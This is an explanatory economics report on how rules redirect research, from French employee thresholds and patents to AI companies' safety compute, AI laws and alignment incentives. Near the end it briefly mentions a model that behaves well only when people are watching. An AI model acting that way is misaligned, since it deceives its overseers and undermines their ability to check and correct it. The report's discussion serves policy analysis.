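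Firms with 49 employees may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so the economists also tested how firms responded when demand for their products grew. For 20,640 manufacturers that exported, they measured how much other countries' imports of each firm's products had grown, leaving out imports from France. For example, a firm that already sold cars to China in 2000 gained from a Chinese boom it had not caused. A 10 percent larger market generally led to about 1.1 percent more patents, and larger firms responded more strongly. Firms with 45 to 49 employees showed no positive response.

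This result held when the economists allowed each firm its own trend. But when they repeated the test for twelve size groups, firms with 25 to 29 employees also responded significantly less than others. The threshold at 50 cannot explain that, and French law adds only minor duties at 25. With twelve tests, one false positive would not be surprising. The estimate for firms with 50 to 54 employees is nearly as low as the one for firms with 45 to 49, but it is too imprecise to be very informative.

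### Estimating the loss for the whole economy

The estimated loss of innovation is 5.4 percent in the 2021 working paper and 5.7 percent in the published article. The published estimate implies that French growth would be about 1.72 percent a year without the rule, instead of 1.62 percent. About four fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less than they otherwise would at the same size. Most of the rest comes from fewer new firms entering the market.

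The economists estimated the 2.6 percent tax rate by comparing how fast patenting rises with size among firms with 10 to 45 employees and among firms with 50 to 100. The slope for the larger firms is 0.949 times the slope for the smaller ones. In their model, this ratio equals the square of the share of profit that large firms keep, which gives the tax rate. The estimate does not come directly from the drop at 45 to 49 employees. They then used the model to calculate what France would look like without the tax.

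This makes the estimated 5.7 percent loss very uncertain. The two slopes are 1.80 and 1.71, and the margin of error on the difference is larger than the difference. When the economists simulated this uncertainty, the middle half of the results ran from a loss of about 1 percent to about 10 percent. The estimate also depends on η. The loss is 9.2 percent if η is 1.3 and 2.9 percent if η is 2. Among exporting manufacturers, the comparison of slopes and the responses to foreign demand both give a loss of 14 to 15 percent. That agreement makes a real loss more believable, but it is little evidence of the loss's size in other industries.

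The estimate also leaves out the benefits of the duties. For example, works councils and profit-sharing may build trust between employers and employees, and the economists say future work should weigh such benefits against the lost innovation.

### Small improvements and breakthroughs

The invented firm with 48 employees can now choose among three projects. Each costs half the extra profit it would bring in before counting the duties. All amounts are yearly.

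| | Employees afterwards | Extra profit | Cost of research | Cost of duties | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvement | 50 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €12,500 | −€2,500 |
| Breakthrough | 100 | €520,000 | €260,000 | €25,000 | €235,000 |
| Labour-saving machine | 48 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |

Without the law, the small improvement, the breakthrough and the labour-saving machine would all be worth pursuing. With it, the small improvement loses money because it takes the firm just past the threshold. The breakthrough costs the firm twice as much in duties, but only about 5 percent of the extra profit. The labour-saving machine raises profit without adding employees, so the firm owes nothing.

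Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen called a patent radical if it was among the 10 percent most cited in its technology and year, and incremental otherwise. Incremental patenting responded much less to foreign demand at firms with 45 to 49 employees than at other firms. The estimated drop in response was close to zero for radical patents, and there was no drop for automation patents.

Neither radical nor automation patents clearly increased in the estimates, although the economists wrote in the working paper that regulated firms tend to "swing for the fence". The estimated rise in automation patents is small and not statistically significant. Their share rose because other patents fell, just as the safety share rose in the earlier example of the shrinking firm.

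The law should discourage radical innovation at slightly smaller firms. If the example firm had 30 employees, a small improvement would leave it with 32 and no new duties, but the breakthrough would take it to 82 and cost it €20,500 in duties. By the formulas and values in the appendix, firms just below the threshold should do about a quarter more radical innovation than they would without the law, and firms a few products smaller should do about 30 percent less. The regressions on radical patents separate out only firms with 45 to 49 employees, so they could not detect the predicted fall among smaller firms.

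Separating the two kinds of innovation reduces the estimated total loss only from 5.7 to 5.3 percent, because most innovation is incremental.

Other labour rules may have the opposite effect. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen cite a 2014 study by Griffith and Macartney, who compared multinational firms' patents across countries and found that stricter job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. This is possibly because firms avoid risky projects when they cannot easily dismiss people if the projects fail. The French result concerns a rule with a threshold, so it may not apply to labour law in general.

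### Deciding which patents are radical

Citations measure how much later inventors drew on a patent, not how much it helped its owner grow. The economists did find that a firm's first highly cited patent went with about 8 percent more employees over the next few years, compared with about 3 percent for a less cited patent. But 8 percent growth would take a firm from 48 employees to about 52, just past the threshold. The difference between the two kinds of patent is therefore much smaller than in the invented example, and the explanation is weaker than it first appears.

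Radical patents are also rare by definition, so a moderate fall in them would be hard to detect.

The economists' second measure used the text of patents, which Google has summarised as a set of 64 numbers for each patent. They compared each patent's numbers with the average for American patents filed in the same field over the previous five years, and called the most unusual patents radical. The results were similar, though there was also a weak fall in the most novel quarter of patents at firms with 45 to 49 employees.

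The two measures of how radical a patent is have a correlation of only 0.1. It could be reassuring that two such different measures gave similar results, but the low correlation could also mean that at least one of them does not measure radical innovation well. The appendix also calculates the distance between two patents by multiplying the numbers that represent their texts and adding up the results. This sum normally gets larger as two texts become more alike, so unless the economists reversed it before ranking the patents, the ones they ranked as most novel would be the most ordinary.

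### Firms that hide employees

In the tax records, firms declare their own number of employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared these numbers with payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. Far more firms have 49 employees than 50 in the tax records, but this spike disappears in the payroll records. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold.

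Firms seem able to avoid the rules that start at fifty employees by under-reporting their headcount. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared number of employees passed 49, but barely changed when the real number passed 50. Firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as those that did not.

Under-reporting of employees could explain part of the drop in patenting. Suppose 1,000 firms have 45 to 49 employees and 80 of them, or 8 percent, patent. If 300 larger firms falsely declare 49 employees and only 12 of them patent, the measured share falls to about 7 percent although no firm has changed its research. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-report perform worse economically than others of their size, so they may well patent less too. The result of the foreign demand test is harder to explain this way because the test follows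 changes in each firm's patents.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen reply that the payroll data also have errors, since up to 18 percent of the values for hours are estimates and the data leave out agency workers. They add that their estimate of the total loss uses firms further from the threshold. But that estimate still treats firms above 50 employees as subject to the tax, although many of them had no works council. A firm that can hide two employees also has little reason to give up a profitable improvement that requires hiring them. Some firms probably hold back, but under-reporting makes it less likely that the loss is as large as 5.7 percent.

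### Rules that begin at a certain size

Firms near a threshold tend to adjust whatever the rule measures, as Japanese carmakers did with the weight of their cars and drug companies with the number of patients. A threshold based on employees favours inventions that save labour, while one based on sales would favour inventions that cut costs without increasing sales.

The effect also depends on how suddenly the duties begin. If the invented firm paid 2.5 percent only on the profit from employees beyond the fiftieth, it would pay nothing for growing from 48 to 50, and the small improvement would be worth making. Some duties can't be divided this way, because a firm either has a works council or it doesn't, but lawmakers can introduce them gradually. Since 2017 a single staff committee has replaced the works council and the health and safety committee (Lab, *Suppression de l'agrément pour les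 organismes dispensant des formations SSCT ou CSE*, 2026). Firms need one from 11 employees, but below 50 it has fewer powers and no compulsory budget, according to *CSE -50 SALARIES* (SEVO PSL 95, 2026), a fact sheet for employers. Under a 2019 law, some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. Both changes should make crossing it less costly, but the patent data end in 2007, so we can't tell from them whether firms now innovate more.

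Raising a threshold frees the firms below the new level but creates the same problem for larger ones. In 2024 a French parliamentary report proposed moving the threshold for the staff committee's wider role from 50 employees to 250. The transport union FGTE-CFDT criticised the plan in *Fin annoncée du dialogue social dans les TPE/PME* (2024). Far fewer firms would be close to the new threshold, but each would probably do more research, since larger firms patent more.

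The number of firms near the threshold also matters. France has many firms with almost 50 employees, so small changes in each can add up. If nearly all the firms in an industry are far above a threshold, as may be true for some AI laws that apply only to larger firms, few have a reason to stay small, though all still bear the cost of complying.

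## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to protect something, such as clean air, patients' safety or privacy. The table shows whether research moved toward that goal in each case, and what happened to other research.

| Case | Kind of rule | What economists measured | Did research move toward the goal? | Other research | Strength of the evidence |
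|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur scrubbers | Near-mandate, then a permit market | Patents, performance of scrubbers in use | Mainly toward lower cost under the mandate, and toward cleaner exhaust under permits | Not measured | Moderate, no comparison group |
| Car exhaust limits | Performance standard beyond existing technology | Patents | Yes | Not measured | Moderate, no comparison group |
| Carbon dioxide standards for cars | Performance standard for the average car sold | Patents on clean and petrol technology | Yes | No fall in petrol patents | Fairly strong |
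| Airbags | Performance standard that kept changing | Patents | Probably, after a detour into automatic belts | Not measured | Weak |
| Drug approval | Premarket approval | New drugs, clinical trials | Toward benefits that companies can prove quickly | Fewer new drugs after 1962, few long trials | Fairly strong for cancer trials, moderate for the 1962 law |
| Easier approval of devices | Premarket approval relaxed | Patents, accidents | Only where liability probably rose too | No clear change in related devices | Strong for total patents, moderate for safety |
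| CT scanner accidents | Lawsuits, bad publicity, threat of new rules | Patents, new products | Yes | No large fall | Fairly strong, but several causes at once |
| Data protection | Limits on the use of an input | Patents, product sales, research spending | Slightly toward using less data, unclear for privacy | Some of it fell | Mixed |
| French labour law | Duties that begin at 50 employees | Patents | No technological goal | Fewer small improvements | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size |

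Research mostly followed what was profitable under the rule, which did not always serve what lawmakers wanted to protect. When plants gained nothing from cleaner exhaust, inventors made scrubbers cheaper. Drug companies chose patients in whom they could show a benefit soon. Few of the studies in the table looked closely at firms' other research, so in most cases we can't tell whether firms hired more people or moved the ones they had.

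### Five conditions

The cases suggest that a rule is more likely to prompt research on what it protects if:

- regulators, buyers or courts can measure the result they want
- the rule demands more than firms already achieve
- better results still earn a reward once a firm has met the minimum
- somebody pays when a product fails
- firms have no cheaper way to comply, such as changing what they sell, avoiding an input or doing well only on the official test

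None of these is strictly necessary, and each has at least one case that does not fit.

Engineers know what to work on when a regulation sets a measurable target. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think this helps explain why carbon dioxide standards worked, since the standards specify the physical quantity that has to improve. The GDPR sets no such quantity, and much of the invention it prompted went into software for documenting compliance. Liability is the exception. Courts set no target in advance, yet makers of simple medical devices seem to have done more safety research after losing a legal defence. Those firms knew what to fix because they had years of accident reports to learn from.

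Much of the evidence suggests that a rule must be binding to redirect innovation. The European Union set carmakers voluntary carbon dioxide targets for 2008, and only two met them. Hounshell and co-authors' work on nitrogen oxide controls supports the same conclusion. The compulsory car standards announced around 2010 are a less clear case, because carmakers could have met them with existing petrol and diesel technology, yet patents on electric cars rose. One explanation is that firms expected the limits to keep tightening. In 1988, scrubber inventors innovated in anticipation of a rule that never took effect, and ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a think tank's review of several industries, notes that firms may do this.

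The scrubbers are also the best evidence that firms need a reward for going beyond the minimum, but the reward has to be large enough to affect what they do. The permit market rewarded every ton of sulphur removed, yet patents kept falling because permits were cheap. A continuing reward matters most when the standard is modest. The 1970 exhaust limits offered carmakers nothing for exceeding them and still led to the catalytic converter, because the limits were far beyond what existing technology could meet.

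Japan's Top Runner programme kept its standards moving in another way, by basing future fuel economy targets on the best performer already in the industry. Leading could still be an advantage, despite the perverse incentive that Jaffe and colleagues describe, in which success invites a stricter standard, because the leading firm had already met the new target and its rivals had to catch up. Japanese standards prompted more additional clean patents than European or American ones, partly because Japan had binding targets years earlier.

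Making a firm pay for failures works only if the firm has the money and can make the product safer. Rogers cites an estimate that lawsuits can cost American device makers up to 3.8 percent of their revenue. After the FDA stopped reviewing some devices, a much larger share of lawsuits against small makers ended in bankruptcy, and small firms improved safety less than large ones. DuPont had plenty of money but had only supplied the plastic, so it left the market.

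Companies began more vaccine trials after Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits in 1986. This does not necessarily contradict the condition, because Finkelstein counted all vaccine trials and did not ask whether the new vaccines were safer than the old ones. Protection from lawsuits can increase research on a product without increasing research on its safety.

Cheaper ways to comply weakened several rules. Power plants bought low-sulphur coal, carmakers installed automatic belts, and websites used pop-up notices to get consent for tracking. European carmakers had even more options, including selling diesel cars and doing well only in laboratory tests, yet patents on clean technology still rose. Klier and Linn (2016), cited by Rozendaal and Vollebergh, found that carmakers could not have achieved their gains in fuel economy just by making cars lighter and less powerful, so they must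 also have adopted new technology. Cheaper ways to comply probably reduce research without stopping it.

This condition is also in tension with ITIF's conclusion, a common piece of advice, that flexibility in how to comply generally helps innovation. The exhaust limits support that conclusion, since Ford, General Motors and Honda all tried different solutions. But flexibility also let power plants switch to lower-sulfur coal instead of buying better scrubbers, which made the air cleaner at low cost but did little to encourage new technology.

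We drew these conditions from the same few cases we use to test them, and there are more possible combinations of conditions than cases. We therefore can't say which condition matters most, or how many a rule must meet.

### Whether safety research crowds out other research

The evidence against crowding out is strongest for cars. Carbon dioxide standards increased clean patents, and Rozendaal and Vollebergh's estimates rule out more than a tiny immediate fall in petrol patents. The studies of vaccines and CT scanners also found little crowding out, though they could not rule it out.

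Data protection looks more burdensome. Frey and colleagues found a small fall in AI patenting in the EU. Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR reduced the profits of companies selling to Europeans, mainly by raising their costs, which leaves them less money for research. Martin and von Grafenstein cite studies finding that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by about 22 to 25 percent relative to American trends after the GDPR took effect, mostly because American investors pulled back. Compliance can also take up researchers' time. A Scandinavian medical consortium reported spending more time on complying with the GDPR than on its research.

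The car and data results can both be right. In the earlier model of a firm with two uses for its budget, a carbon dioxide standard is like a rise in p_s, the return on safety, while the GDPR is more like a fall in p_c, the return on capability.

The car studies count only car patents, so they could still miss some crowding out. The standards added about 130 clean patents a year, and a loss that small would go unnoticed if spread across other industries. Research on one solution can also compete with research on another. Barbieri, who studied car patents and fuel prices, suggests that within green research the competition is mainly between improving conventional cars and developing low-emission ones. A rule that favours one way of making a product safer might likewise draw people away from other ways.

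Crowding out seems likely to be small when a rule adds a reward for safety and firms can hire. It should be larger when the rule makes research in general more expensive or when few people have the necessary skills.

### Whether more regulation means more safety research

Medical devices are the clearest case in which loosening a rule went with more safety research. The table compares four events.

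| Event | Review before sale | Risk of being sued | Safety patents | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices moved from Class III to Class II | Relaxed | Mostly unchanged | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Devices moved from Class II to Class I, 1996 and 1998 | Removed | Probably rose | Chance of at least one a year about doubled | Fell |
| Devices moved from Class II to Class I, 2015 | Removed | Unchanged | Not measured | No significant change |
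| CT scanner accidents, from 2009 | Unchanged | Rose, along with bad publicity | About doubled | Not measured |

Safety research rose in the two events where firms probably had more to lose from accidents, whether or not the FDA also relaxed its review. Relaxing review on its own had little effect on safety. A firm that loses a legal defence is still subject to a different part of the law. So the device evidence supports liability, perhaps combined with pressure from buyers, more than deregulation.

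Easier approval changed what firms worked on. Rogers sorted patents by topic and found that after moves from Class III to Class II, research grew most in areas such as catheters and coatings, some of which may also make treatment safer. After moves from Class II to Class I, it grew in areas such as connectors and modular parts, which probably made devices cheaper.

These results call for caution. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had already judged the Class II review insufficient to assure safety, so the effects of removing that review are weak evidence about the effects of removing a stricter one. Accidents still fall when Rogers adjusts for how often doctors used the devices, but that adjustment was possible for only 15 device types. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier draft, describes some of the estimates as noisy. In that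 draft, moving a device type from Class III to Class II added about 15 patents a year, while the preferred estimate in the 2025 version is 11.6. Both versions find an increase, but its size depends on the method.

The main benefit of review before sale may be to keep dangerous products off the market, as the FDA did with thalidomide. A count of safety patents would not measure that benefit, so the device evidence does not show that such review is useless.

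### What the whole literature can miss

Patents miss a lot of safety work. A firm that tests its product more thoroughly, or trains its staff better, may prevent accidents without having anything to patent. Firms' willingness to patent also changes over time. Popp notes that the number of patents American inventors obtained per dollar of research fell over much of the twentieth century. Some economists concluded that good ideas were getting harder to find, and others that inventors had become less inclined to patent them. A fall in patents after a new rule could likewise mean that firms are finding fewer good ideas or that they are patenting fewer of them.

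Counting different patents can reverse a study's result. Tomić and Dragičević found that privacy patents grew by 23 percent in the EU after the GDPR and by 47 percent in the United States. When they counted only patents with applicants from at least two countries or inventors from at least three, a common sign of quality, the growth was 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the United States.

Governments don't assign rules at random, either. The FDA mostly eased rules on devices with good safety records, and regulators often set car standards with existing technology in mind. The estimates therefore describe products that were ready for the change, and other products might respond differently. Researchers also tend to study what they have data on. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the GDPR's best-studied effect is on online tracking, perhaps because good data were easy to get, while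 medical research may have suffered more.

Journals may also prefer striking results, which would make published effects too large. Suppose a rule's true effect is to raise safety patents by 5 percent, and many teams study it with data so noisy that their estimates typically miss by 5 percentage points. Only estimates above about 10 percent would be statistically significant. About one team in six would get such an estimate, and these estimates would average between 12 and 13 percent. If journals published only these, readers would think the rule was two and a half times as effective as it is. We don't know how strong this bias is here, but journals have published some studies that found no effect, including early work on fuel economy standards.

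Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah find that most studies cover well-established industries and look at one type of rule at a time. In most of these cases, people already knew how the product caused harm, such as sulphur damaging lungs and forests or a crash throwing people against the dashboard. Rogers's results on the age of devices suggest that lighter review is riskier for newer technology, so the success of liability with hospital beds and ventilator tubing is a poor guide to products whose dangers nobody has seen yet.

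## Safety spending and legal duties at AI companies in 2026

AI companies publish little about how much safety research they do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. No leading AI company appears to have published an audited figure. The laws described below require companies to write documents, test their models or report accidents, depending on the place, but none requires a particular amount of safety research.

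### Where the computing power goes

The research group Epoch AI estimates that most of AI companies' expenses go to compute, the computing power of the specialised chips that run AI systems. Companies use compute to serve customers, build stronger models and do safety research, so how they divide it gives a rough idea of their priorities.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish financial accounts. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used them to calculate that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent went to research, model development, Anthropic's own use of its models and free users of Claude. The table compares Gan's figures with Epoch AI's estimates, which Gan also reports.

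| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers | Company accounts |
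| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Company accounts |

Epoch AI estimates the leading developers' compute from outside the companies, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes these estimates as more tentative than Epoch's usual data. Anthropic's accounts are firmer, but they don't separate the cost of research from the cost of serving free users. Neither source separates safety research from capability research.

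Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it buys most of its compute under commitments made years ahead. So in any given month, extra compute for safety research has to be taken from customers or capability research, as in the earlier model of a firm with a fixed budget. Over a year or two, the company can buy more. Between April and June 2026 it spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure, against $1.39 billion in the same months of 2025.

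### One week in July

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent of research compute that week.

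Anthropic based the estimate on best-effort labels of what each job was for. A single week can also be unusual. For example, if safety teams use 6 units of compute every week and capability teams use 94 while training a large model, the safety share is 6 percent. When the training ends and capability use falls to 54 units, the safety share rises to 10 percent.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If 73 percent of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety research used roughly $390 million of compute in those six months, or a little over 4 percent of the total. The true amount would be lower if free users accounted for a large part of the 73 percent.

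As with the shrinking firm in the earlier example, the share of research devoted to safety can change differently from the amount. Anthropic's spending on compute roughly quadrupled in a year, so safety's share of it could have halved while spending on safety compute doubled.

Compute figures also leave out staff time and any sales lost because of safety measures. A researcher who writes a test or studies a small model needs few chips, so safety could be a larger share of Anthropic's staff than of its compute. Anthropic told investors that it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep pace.

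There is less evidence on research by the wider industry. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus) cites a 2024 study which found that nearly 90 percent of AI companies do no research on responsible AI. That figure covers AI companies in general, so it is weak evidence about the few that train the most powerful models.

### Deciding what counts as safety research

Any figure for safety research depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. If a law or a public promise rewarded companies for devoting a high share of their research to safety, they would have a reason to count such work as safety research, much as drug companies got common diseases counted as rare ones.

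Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capability research for rules that would limit how much compute companies use for it. The definition is meant to work even when companies relabel their projects, and to let reasonable experts agree on most cases. It counts doubtful cases as capability research, but it does not cover everything an AI company does. That would be the simplest definition, but a limit based on it would hold back safety research as well. Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work ends up making models more powerful.

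A safety share under their definition would therefore tend to be too low, while a share that a company calculates for its own publicity may well be too high. Two companies doing the same work could report shares of 5 and 15 percent.

### Who could check the figures

Anthropic argues that compute is worth measuring because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the company's own bookkeeping makes compute harder to measure than this suggests. Anthropic told investors that it treats compute as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan concludes that AI companies do not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need.

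Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips, since it could otherwise do capability research in a data centre the auditors never see. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants these reports mainly as a step towards slowing AI development. They would also provide the first reliable data on the share of compute that goes to safety research.

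METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed its staff, but did not examine its safety spending. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

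Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. An audit of safety spending could run into the same problem, since a detailed account of a company's compute would interest its rivals, though a single audited percentage would reveal much less.

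Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as how it divides its compute. If that happens, an independently checked figure for the share of compute used for safety could become public without any law requiring it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. It is the best-known public commitment of this kind.

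OpenAI's promise of compute for alignment was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount. Suppose a company has 100 chips in 2023, sets aside 20 for alignment and doubles its total every year. By 2027 it has 1,600 chips, and those 20 are little more than 1 percent of the total. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, alignment's share of its compute would probably have fallen well below 20 percent.

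Figueroa and colleagues report that OpenAI disbanded the team without ever giving it the promised compute. A former leader of the team complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team and moved the members to product development, whereas the firm in the earlier example moves people to safety.

The case shows that a voluntary commitment can mean little when outsiders can't observe whether a company keeps it. OpenAI published no regular account of the team's compute, and nobody outside the company could require one. The case suggests that a legal requirement would need reliable measurement, but one broken promise does not show that such a requirement would work better.

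In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, a larger share than OpenAI had offered. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below that, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic's is a share of compute and the proposed third is a share of money that also pays for staff and covers a wider range of work.

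### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the new laws. It covers companies anywhere in the world whose AI systems people use in the EU. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

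The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to dangers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For scale, 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $490 million.

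A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it promise to write a safety framework describing the risks they will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. They also promise to provide enough staff, money and compute for managing those risks, but the code doesn't specify how much. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a commitment on safety spending.

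California and New York have their own laws for companies that train the most powerful models, known as frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the European fines. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the California law but gives companies less time to report an incident.

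| Rule | Main duty | Kind of duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Describe the model and summarise its training data | Document | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Test and report, with a loosely defined result | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Write and follow a safety framework, assess risks | Document and test | Voluntary |
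| California | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and report incidents, normally within 15 days | Document and report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Document and report | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules requires research. The European duty to reduce serious risks comes closest to requiring a result, but unlike the carbon dioxide standards for cars, the AI Act sets no numerical limit for judging whether a model is safe enough. The duty to test may still prompt some research, since developers have no established tests for some of the dangers they must assess.

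The United States has no general federal law on AI. Chan and Huamani write that President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. A White House framework for testing models before release is voluntary, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have independent auditors assess their controls, and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that they did not promise any compute for safety research.

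As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The directors decide how much safety research that purpose requires. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose most of the directors.

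Anthropic supports state transparency laws but has argued that transparency alone is not enough and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and penalise unsafe practices.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

There is little direct evidence of how these laws affect research, mainly because the laws are so new. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied AI-enabled medical devices over a six-year period, comparing the number of approved devices, patent filings and venture capital funding before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average values in OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries.

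The result is some evidence against the prediction that the Act would quickly stifle medical AI in Europe. It is weaker evidence that the Act has no effect. Firms responded to announced car emission standards years before governments enforced them, but those firms knew the number they had to reach. Medical AI companies could not tell from the first version of the Act exactly what they would have to do. Medical devices in Europe also already needed approval under other laws, so the Act added less regulatory burden than it might elsewhere.

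Their study also measures the rate of innovation, not its direction. Approvals, patents and funding might all have stayed about the same if medical AI companies had moved a tenth of their researchers from new features to safety. The companies the study covers mostly build specialised products, so it provides even less evidence about developers of general-purpose models.

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, by Hajdari, offers a second piece of evidence, a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their AI governance disclosures, 47 percent have their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. That does not follow from the data, because the Act also binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, and the analysis did not establish which companies the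 law covers.

The 47 percent is also a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, or roughly 205 companies, cite the Act. About 96 of these, or 3 percent of the whole sample, are based outside the EU. Nearly 40 percent of these foreign companies are information technology firms, and many of them probably cite the Act because they sell in Europe. According to the analysis, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have followed parts of the code of practice to keep access to the European market.

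The companies that cite the Act tend to have a clear AI plan and board oversight, and to be open about the data they use. They do less well on work that would uncover harm, and even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Across the whole sample, only 12.4 percent require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. The analysis compares companies at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the Act caused any of these practices or whether better-organised companies are more likely to mention it.

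Larger effects may come once the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, start to apply. Companies will then have to check whether such systems could harm people's rights before using them. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety laws. It then had to negotiate the final text with national governments. Economists studying the rules' effects will have to decide whether to look for a response from the Act's announcement, its original deadline or the new one.

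## Whether regulation would increase alignment research inside AI companies

Regulation would probably increase some kinds of safety work at AI companies, especially testing and documentation. An increase in alignment research is less certain, since that research is harder to measure and companies already fund some of it because it improves their products. Any forecast has to rely on the older cases and a handful of economic models. The models help explain how a rule might work, but none uses data on how AI companies have responded to regulation.

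### What companies would pay for without a rule

A rule adds only the research that companies would not have done anyway, and some alignment work is profitable without one. For example, companies train their models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which teaches the models to follow instructions, and customers pay for models that do. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that AI may become easier to control simply because companies compete for customers on tasks such as writing code.

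But customers reward only the behavior they notice. A coding model that ignores instructions loses sales, while a model that behaves well only when people are watching may sell as well as an honest one until something goes wrong. So commercial demand probably supports research on everyday reliability much better than research on deception or on controlling stronger future models.

The benefits of alignment research also spill over to rivals. Suppose a new method costs $50 million to develop and is worth $30 million to each of four companies. Together they would gain $120 million, but no company will pay for the method alone if the others can copy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists such spillovers, large upfront costs and the race for market share among the reasons AI companies fund too little safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends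 compulsory insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

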